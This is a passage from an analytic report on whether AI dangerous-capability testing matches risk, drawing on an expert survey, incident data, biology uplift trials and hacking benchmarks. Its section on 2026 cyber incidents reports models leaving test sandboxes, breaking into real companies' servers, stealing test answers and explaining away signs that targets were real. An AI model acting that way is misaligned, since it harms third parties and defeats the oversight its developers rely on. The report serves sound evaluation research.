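Unpublished tests are probably spread unevenly across domains. The British institute works on domains critical to national security and public safety, and its American counterpart has a similar focus. If unpublished government testing follows the same priorities, public counts understate the share of testing that goes to weapons and hacking rather than diffuse harms. Companies may have unpublished work that would have the opposite effect, such as studies of how their own users respond to persuasion, but outsiders cannot count that either.

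## Does testing effort follow the size of the risk?

Counts of tests show roughly where assessors focus their effort. To show that this focus is biased, a critic also needs to estimate how much of the total risk each area accounts for. Nobody has a direct estimate, but there are two substitutes, expert forecasts and records of past harm.

### What 272 experts expected

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

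For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. For example, an expert might put 60 points on "substantial", 25 on "severe" and 15 on "catastrophic". The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

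In this study, harm is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or leads to an intangible outcome such as global democratic collapse or a total surveillance state. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. Diffuse harm is therefore more likely to count here than under OpenAI's definition of severity, which is limited to deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. Financial losses can also add up to a catastrophe without any single large event. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes a panelist who imagined 200 graphic designers each losing a year's income of $50,000. Their combined loss is $10 million, but if two million workers each lost $50,000, the total would reach $100 billion.

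Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations it was still above 10% for five of them and above 5% for all.

These are very high probabilities for a five-year period. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts are not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. They also cite forecasting tournaments that estimated only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though with a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million.

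Any exaggeration may well be uneven across risks, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. On average, they claimed expertise in about eight of the 24. Only 34 claimed it for environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. Different risks were therefore rated by partly different groups of people, and one group may be more pessimistic than another. Uneven exaggeration would distort comparisons between risks, but overstating every risk threefold would not, because the proportions would stay the same.

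### The ranking beside the tests

The five risks with the highest average severity are almost tied, at 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. The chance of catastrophe differs more among them, so the table shows it for those five and for two other risks, misalignment and environmental harm. The last column summarises the counts of tests and reports.

| Risk | Experts with expertise | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Testing so far |
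|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | Heavy for hacking and biology, light for persuasion |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | Heavy |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | Hardly any |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% | Varies greatly between companies |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% | No capability tests, some reporting of energy use |
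| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | None |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 7% | Many public benchmark questions |

Most of these figures come from Saeri and colleagues. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information are less certain because they come from a PPC Land article that gives the wrong risk as the experts' most common top concern. The order of the risks is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap.

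Developers test most heavily for weapons and hacking, which the experts also thought were among the most likely sources of catastrophe. But part of this agreement comes from the way the study groups risks. "Dangerous capabilities" includes cyber-offence and weapons development, but also persuasion and political strategy, which developers rarely test. An expert who rated the category highly because they feared manipulation would appear to support testing for hacking. "Weapons and cyberattacks" also includes lethal autonomous weapons, which have no domain in the Future of Life Institute's table of developers' tests.

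Competitive dynamics is the risk that companies or states race to build AI and release unsafe systems as a result. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, study co-author Peter Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Testing a model can't measure how rushed its developer is, so the evidence has to come from how companies behave. For example, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. The lack of capability tests for competitive dynamics is therefore not a sign of measurability bias.

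Environmental harm fits the streetlight argument even less well. A data centre's electricity use is far easier to measure than a model's ability to help with a weapon, so if assessors chose what was easy to measure, they would cover it thoroughly. They leave environmental harm out of dangerous capability assessment because it isn't a capability. A critic may still think companies should do more about it, but the difficulty of measuring it doesn't explain why they don't.

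Power centralisation is a more serious problem for the view that testing follows risk. It has the third-highest chance of catastrophe in the table and hardly any tests. However, the study defines it mainly as an economic process, in which those who own powerful AI gain wealth and influence at everyone else's expense. The experts' reasons included economies of scale in computing and the advantage companies gain from access to their own models. Competition authorities could investigate these, but testing a model would reveal little about them. Assessors could test for a narrower danger, such as AI agents that would help an official carry out an unlawful order. Nobody knows how much of the 18% chance of catastrophe comes from such dangers, so the size of the testing gap is also unknown.

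Manipulation of public opinion looks like the clearest case of neglect. Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation and influence at 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality, where people no longer agree on basic facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Persuasion experiments are relevant to both of the risks about public opinion, and assessors already know how to run them. Concern and estimated harm can differ, though. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. The experts may have been swayed by how vivid a risk was, or they may have cared about harms that the severity scale missed.

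The drop in the chance of catastrophe between the two scenarios roughly indicates how much harm a finding could help prevent. The drop is about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, 8 for misalignment, 7 for power centralisation and 5 for environmental harm. By this measure, the heavily tested risks still rank near the top, and the gap between them and the two neglected social risks is wider. But the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, so different experts may have imagined different policies. A risk that starts higher can also fall further. And many mitigations, such as a law against reckless releases, would not depend on a capability test.

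### Why the percentages are not risk shares

According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the experts' percentages into a single figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For instance, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a total used to calculate each risk's share would count the same attack twice.

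The highest level also has no upper limit, so an 18% chance of losing $100 billion and an 18% chance of losing $10 trillion would both appear in the table as 18%, even though the second expected loss is 100 times larger. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with intangible harms. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths, but their scale puts it at the same level as one million. If they are right, the table understates the relative size of the risk from power centralisation.

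This limits what anyone can conclude about how to divide a testing budget. The estimates all fall between 5% and 21.5%, so the largest risk appears to be at most about four times the smallest. Much of that similarity comes from the scale, which can hide a hundredfold difference in losses. If the risks really were that similar, differences in how much each test reveals could easily matter more than differences in risk, and concentrating heavily on hacking might be the best use of the money. The survey is good evidence that experts take several barely tested risks seriously, but it can't show that a particular split between hacking and manipulation is wrong.

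### What incident records can show

The other measure of risk is harm that has already occurred. MIT's AI Incident Tracker links the study's risk categories to more than 1,400 incidents, according to MIT Sloan. Counting these incidents by domain would give a simple but biased estimate of each domain's share of the risk. An event gets into a public database only if someone notices it, realises that AI was involved and makes it public. A company that finds an intruder on its servers can do all three, but a voter swayed by months of conversation with a chatbot may never notice the influence.

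Suppose there are 100 harmful AI hacking incidents and 1,000 harmful cases of AI manipulation in one year. If people record half of the hacks and 1% of the manipulation cases in a database, it will contain 50 hacks and 10 cases of manipulation. A reader would conclude that hacking was five times as common as manipulation, when it was a tenth as common.

Incident counts also work badly for rare disasters. If nobody has yet used AI to start an epidemic, the database will have no entry for it, however likely it may be next year. And a simple count gives a small fraud the same weight as the theft of a hospital's records. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the risk from diffuse or very rare harms is small.

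AI companies have records that outsiders lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. So people are trying to misuse models in domains with few tests as well as in those with many. But the company's investigators looked for and recognised these cases, so they leave out any gradual effect of the model on its ordinary users.

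### The cyber incidents of 2026

The best-documented events of 2026 were break-ins. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, and had reduced some of their usual safeguards to see the full extent of what they could do. The models got out of that environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

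The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack.

Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. One outside company had built all four tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious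 package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

Other testers had similar experiences. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing.

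These incidents are strong evidence that at least one easily tested domain was dangerous. The experts finished rating the risks in November 2025, before any of the incidents, so their high rating of cyberattacks can't be a reaction to them. The incidents make it hard to argue that assessors were wasting their time testing for hacking ability, though they don't show whether hacking scores gave useful warning.

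The incidents also don't suggest that hacking has been tested more than enough. The head of EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious flaws that nobody had published. His team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Hacking tests are easy to score, but keeping them informative may no longer be cheap.

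However, the incidents are weak evidence of how large the cyber risk is compared with other risks. The published accounts report no deaths and no losses anywhere near $100 billion. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are in place.

It isn't clear that all of these break-ins should count towards cyber risk. In the Delphi study, "weapons and cyberattacks" means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that its surroundings were real. A database could reasonably list these events under misalignment, which is much harder to score than hacking. They would then be a reason to do more work on a domain that assessors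 would be expected to neglect under the streetlight argument.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. That is a good reason to take hacking seriously, but it isn't an independent check on whether testing follows risk, because OpenAI based the announcement on internal evaluations and expert assessments, which are part of the testing.

### How both yardsticks could inherit the bias

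The streetlight argument predicts that assessors will learn most about the risks that are easiest to measure. If experts base their opinions on what assessors have learned, those risks will also look larger to them. Testing effort could then closely match expert opinion even if neither reflected the actual size of the risks.

The Delphi study shows signs of this. Explaining why cyberattacks ranked so high, Slattery told Burnham that coding and hacking were among the areas "where we're seeing the fastest growth in AI capability". People see that growth largely through tests. One panelist, quoted by PPC Land, relied on "benchmark extrapolations and time-horizon studies" to predict that by 2030 models would complete software tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours. This prediction appears in an example of the feedback that Saeri and colleagues gave the experts, so a conclusion drawn from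 benchmarks reached other panelists before they settled their ratings. The panel also included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example of two invented domains, the crisp one held 20% of the harm, but an assessor who gave it nine tenths of the effort found 84% of the discovered harm there. Let w be the weight that experts give to such findings, with the rest of their judgement tracking the true risk. They would then estimate the crisp domain's share as

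(1 − w) · 20% + w · 84%.

When w is one half, the estimate is 52%. A critic who compared the assessor's nine-to-one split with that figure would still find a mismatch but would greatly underestimate its size.

The experts' actual ratings suggest that w is well below 1. If the experts had simply followed the available tests, they would have rated environmental harm and competitive dynamics lower, and they would not have placed power centralisation third by chance of catastrophe and second among their top concerns. They evidently drew on other sources too, such as economics and history. But they might have rated these risks higher still if tests had produced striking results about them. Saeri and colleagues suspect a related distortion in their own scale, since a security disaster may be easier to picture than a gradual social change.

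Incident records have the same problem more directly, because some incidents happened only because people were testing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems during hacking tests, often with safeguards removed for the tests. A company that runs a hundred hacking tests for every persuasion test gives its models a hundred times as many chances to cause a hacking accident as a persuasion accident. A persuasion accident would also be harder to detect, because a volunteer could go home with a false belief and no server log would show it.

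The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of model activity and found three incidents, but missed the transcripts containing a fourth. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It could search that many because attempts to reach the internet leave traces that software can pick out, such as web addresses. Nobody has an equally reliable trace to search for when the harm is a gradual change in users' beliefs.

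Testing can also make a risk look smaller than it was. If assessors discover that a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the developer blocks that kind of help, fewer attacks may follow. Someone looking only at the incident record might then conclude that the tests were unnecessary. The experts' estimates have the same problem, because business as usual includes whatever testing and safeguards companies already had in 2025. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks therefore reflects the risk that remained after years of work on it, whereas testing had done almost nothing to reduce the risk of power centralisation. Because testing could make a risk look either larger or smaller, a critic can't correct for the bias just by lowering the estimate for every well-tested risk.

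### What an independent estimate would need

An estimate that avoided the circularity would have to rest on people and data that test results had not influenced. One way is to separate two quantities that experts usually judge together:

expected harm = chance that models have the capability × harm that would follow if they did.

Estimating the second factor does not require any AI test. Researchers could describe a capability to specialists, without telling them how current models score, and ask what would happen if it became widely available. Epidemiologists could do this for pathogens, and scholars of coups for AI agents that obey unlawful orders. The specialists could start from the harm that already occurs without AI, which has been estimated in some domains. Saeri and colleagues, for example, raised their threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because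 estimates put the yearly damage from cybercrime above $10 billion. The first factor would still depend on tests where they exist, but the tests would affect only that one visible number.

For harms that are already happening, researchers could copy surveys of crime victims, in which a random sample of people describe what has happened to them, including crimes that nobody reported to the police. Researchers could similarly ask each household about AI-assisted fraud, harassment, lost work and dependence on chatbots, with equal effort for each harm. This would correct much of the reporting bias in incident databases. It would still miss people who don't know that a model has misled them, and it could not measure catastrophes that have not yet occurred.

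In the nearer term, MIT's researchers plan to compare what developers and other large companies do about each risk with how concerned the experts are about it, according to MIT Sloan. This would put both on the same set of categories, which nobody has yet done well. But if the researchers use the existing ratings, any influence that test results had on the panel would also affect the comparison.

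The researchers could measure how much test results influence expert opinion by showing the latest results to a random half of the experts in the next survey before they rate the risks. If that half rated hacking higher than the other half did, but power centralisation about the same, the difference would show how much new test results raise concern about the domains they cover. The experiment would not remove the effect of results the experts already knew, so the researchers would also need to ask people who had never followed AI testing.

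## Within a tested domain, does the score track the danger?

Dividing effort well between domains does little good if the scores within a domain don't rise and fall with the danger. Biology and hacking are the best places to check this, because developers test them heavily and we can compare the easier tests with some evidence closer to the harm. That evidence comes from laboratory trials in biology and from real break-ins in hacking.

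### How models came to outscore virologists

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to test whether a model could help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem and asks what caused it or what to do next, and 221 of them include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists wrote the questions from their own experience and other virologists reviewed them. SecureBio then dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and left out some material it considered too hazardous.

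Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities averaged only 22.1%. Much of the reason lies in the marking. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and that a respondent has to pick out all the true ones. Suppose a question has five statements, and someone judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the mark is

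p⁵.

A virologist who is right about 74% of the statements would score 22%, a model that is right about 85% would score 44%, and someone tossing a coin would score 3%. A model can therefore double the expert score of 22% with a fairly modest improvement in judgement, and that expert score doesn't mean that virologists usually give bad advice.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to them. The first model to beat the median expert had come out in February 2024. According to SecureBio, models beat experts because the answer key records what several virologists agreed on, and a model trained on a whole field's writing reproduces this consensus better than most individual specialists do. Scores have risen since o3, and a pre-release model that SecureBio tested later beat every other model it had tried.

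The VCT can therefore still separate models, but it has lost its most useful function. While models scored below virologists, assessors could argue that a model offered a would-be attacker less than an expert would. Now that models outscore virologists, there is no agreement on what a further gain means. Other biology tests have also become less informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information about new models, although a harder group still does. They also found that recent gains are concentrated among difficult tasks that are thought to bear on real risks.

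A model's score when tested alone also doesn't show how well a person would do with its help. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% with only the internet, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Over all the tasks, access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The VCT comparison depends on only ten people, who each answered many questions. On one long virology task, the models made no clear difference. The researchers had given everyone the key paper for that task, so some of the benefit on other tasks may have come from models helping novices find the right source.

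### Novices in the laboratory

Participants in that study did no laboratory work. The largest trial in which novices did is the 153-person trial mentioned earlier, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of the 153, 77 were randomly assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no instruction in biology.

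The five tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells and assembling DNA. Together they simulated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

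That interval is very wide. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, it is consistent with anywhere from 1.6% to 17% succeeding with one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Since so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The partial results favoured people who had the models, who got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also grew cells successfully more often (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the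 planned comparison. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely, at least for novices using those models.

Other laboratory trials have been tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten, in which the group with AI did somewhat better.

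*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a newer trial of its model Beam, which did not involve a laboratory. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 features that a workable plan would need. Reflection warned that the study was small, contained a significant outlier and was not statistically significant, yet concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because a small trial can easily miss a large difference, and comparing two models with each other doesn't show what either adds to an ordinary web search. The comparison was better suited to Reflection's other question, whether Beam would add to the help that people could already get from Kimi K3, but answering it required a larger sample.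 Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Even a precise laboratory result would not be a direct estimate of harm. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into a single project. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain.

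### Missing skill or outdated models?

The results of the knowledge tests and the laboratory trial conflict, and there are two main explanations. One is that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, not from reading. If so, a written test can overstate danger however hard its questions are. Some of Hong and colleagues' observations fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

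The other explanation is that the trial tested models that were already going out of date. Participants started with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and got access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Active Site published the results in February 2026. By December 2026, the first models were about a year and a half old.

The best evidence for this second view comes from a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reconstructed what the participants with models had done in the DNA task. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which takes reasoning but no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 who requested materials counted as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered both right and wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that 27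 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. Their success rate at the bench was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

The models had often given bad advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so the researchers expect that newer trials could show more uplift.

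The 41% may overstate the novices' skill, since those who chose the right DNA may also have been the more careful workers. And a model that now answers correctly has not yet helped anyone finish the procedure. But the reanalysis shows that a lack of hand skills can't be the whole explanation. It also exposes a weakness in the knowledge tests. Experts write the questions, and they know which details matter. A novice may leave those details out, get a wrong answer and not realise it is wrong.

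"Tacit knowledge" also covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but need years to learn to diagnose a new kind of failure. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task that was supposed to depend on having a teacher. If Jia and colleagues are right, the scarce skill is troubleshooting, which is roughly what the VCT tests and what models are good at. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that developers may wrongly feel safe if they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier and test their models with poor benchmarks.

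The knowledge tests probably overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help novices, but they may not overstate how much the models of late 2026 can. Novices are also only one kind of attacker. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans for a catastrophic scenario with models than without (average scores of 0.64 and 0.37), although graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

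### Hacking contests and simulated networks

In hacking, the easy-to-run tests already closely resemble the harmful activity, but they saturate quickly, meaning that models soon score near the maximum. Cybench, one of the best-known suites, consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level contests. Such suites saturated mainly because models became much better at hacking, but their design sped this up. The tasks are fixed and fairly short, contestants publish solutions that can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train models on many similar tasks. A high score may therefore reflect skill, memory or both.

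Assessors have turned to simulated networks, often called cyber ranges. The model has to find a way into one machine, use what it finds there to reach others, and continue until it controls a target. If it succeeds at each step with probability s, independently, its chance of completing m steps is

sᵐ.

A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes a three-step challenge 86% of the time and a 30-step attack only 21% of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 99% lifts success on the short challenge to 97%, a change assessors might hardly notice, but lifts success on the long attack to 74%. Long tests can therefore still distinguish between models after short ones have saturated.

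In 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of the company's professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, but OpenAI said its models could not get through realistic network scenarios unless someone gave them the solution code. The same year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. Simulated networks are still simpler than real ones. The designer has to make sure that a route to the target exists, and unless the assessor adds defenders, nobody notices the intruder or shuts it out.

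Evidence from real operations is mixed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Six months earlier, it had concluded from its tests that Claude Opus 4 did not have catastrophic hacking abilities. Both may be true, since the operation fell far short of a catastrophe. But the attackers relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, and the model contributed speed and persistence, which a score for solving hard puzzles doesn't measure.

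The break-ins of 2026 fit the scores better, because models with strong hacking skills did get into real companies' systems. But a hacking score measures what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. It could not have shown that a model would leave its test environment, or that it would explain away the signs that its target was real.

### Cheap tests for every release

OpenAI's split between scalable automated evaluations and resource-intensive deep dives resembles medical screening, in which everyone gets a quick test and doctors investigate the positives. This is a sensible use of resources if the quick test rarely misses a real case and the investigation actually follows. Other companies also rely heavily on automated tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of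 the biology evaluations in recent company reports at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

Release schedules push companies further in this direction. According to a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial (METR, 2026), companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas the trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of work by a team of four. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company that waited for such a trial before every release would fall far behind its competitors.

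Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a large set of questions about biological research. These costs qualify the streetlight argument's first premise, that scorable tests are cheaper to build and run. A question set can cost more to build than a trial, but assessors can then run it on the next model in hours. That advantage shrinks if models outscore experts within months, because assessors can no longer use the set to rule out dangerous capabilities. METR considers the main barrier to more trials to be a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can organise such a study.

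METR proposes keeping the question sets for every release and running trials about twice a year to check what the scores mean. Some dangers would then be discovered only after a model was in use. That may be tolerable if the developer can still tighten its safeguards, but not if it has published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a copy. METR therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

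### What a low score rules out

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is very ambiguous. An easy proxy tests only part of what an attacker would need. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide anyone through it, but a model that can answer them may still fail at everything else an attack requires.

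This can be reconciled with Barnett and Thiergart's view that a success proves a capability is present and a failure proves very little. They were writing about the capability a test measures, while Ho and Berg were writing about the danger. Passing a virology test proves that a model can pass virology tests, but whether the model is dangerous also depends on many other things.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, then sees it pass or fail one of four tests.

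| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy proxy, well run | 98% | 40% | 1% | 38% |
| The same proxy, saturated | 98% | 95% | 9% | 21% |
| The same proxy, badly run | 70% | 40% | 11% | 30% |
| Hard test close to the harm | 70% | 2% | 7% | 90% |

The easy proxy is the best of the four at ruling out danger. Once it saturates, almost every model passes, so a pass barely changes the assessor's estimate of the danger. Only the hard test can come close to establishing danger. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, for example, the expert attacks on hardened software provided much more evidence about the danger than the perfect score on ExploitBench, which provided little.

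A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the assessors tried hard enough to get it to succeed. SecureBio found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, so their raw scores reflected caution more than knowledge, and an attacker might get around the refusals. The number of attempts matters too. Google DeepMind first gave one of its models a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On part of another AI research test, Anthropic reported 0.21 for a version of Claude that METR had already gotten to score 0.51.

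### Do companies' reports support their conclusions?

The argument over companies' reports is largely about which row of that table their tests belong in. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Ho and Berg thought the published tests were not strong evidence that models could do this, but they considered the decision largely justified because the tests could not rule out the possibility either.

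They were less satisfied with how much the reports explained. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and the company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that level, or 125%. No model could have reached the threshold if the scale stopped at 100%, and Anthropic did not say whether the scale stopped there. Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53 and the smaller Sonnet 4 by 1.70, so their scores would be about 63% and 43%. Without the scale or the marking scheme, readers can't judge whether a plan that scores 63% is nearly workable or hopeless.

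Other reports left out more. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests for o3. The model scored near the top of the scale on one and matched or beat experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below its threshold. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison, and did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

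Companies can partly defend leaving out details, because a full account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Ho and Berg accept this for some details, but point out that reports also omit harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores. Another defence is that tests overstate models' abilities, because short tasks require little memory or learning over time, so a company is right to set its thresholds well above expert level. The laboratory trial gives this some support. But a company that believes this should say so before it runs the test and name the score that would change its mind, because afterwards it could use the same argument to explain away any result.

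## What besides measurability could explain which domains are tested?

Ease of scoring affects how companies test for biological danger, but they may have chosen to test for it for other reasons. At least five other explanations would produce a similar list of domains. Companies may concentrate on harms that would be severe and hard to reverse, such as a pandemic. They may be responding to governments, which want to know about weapons and hacking. They may test for whatever could get them sued or embarrassed. They may prefer dangers they can reduce themselves, for example by training a model to refuse to write an attack, over dangers that would require reforming a country's courts. Or the field may still reflect its founders, many of whom were machine-learning researchers worried about losing control of AI.

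The fact that developers test for hacking doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because each one gives developers a reason to test for it. Hacking can do great damage, security agencies care about it, a break-in would embarrass the developer, the developer can restrict access to the model, programmers understand hacking, and a machine can score the tests. The informative cases are those where developers tested a domain that is hard to measure or skipped one that is easy to measure.

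| | Heavily tested | Little tested or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to measure | Hacking, biological knowledge | Environmental cost, persuasion |
| Harder to measure | Loss of control, AI self-improvement | Concentration of power |

If measurability alone determined what developers test, they would report environmental impact and test persuasion, but they would not test loss of control or self-improvement.

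### Hard to measure but tested anyway

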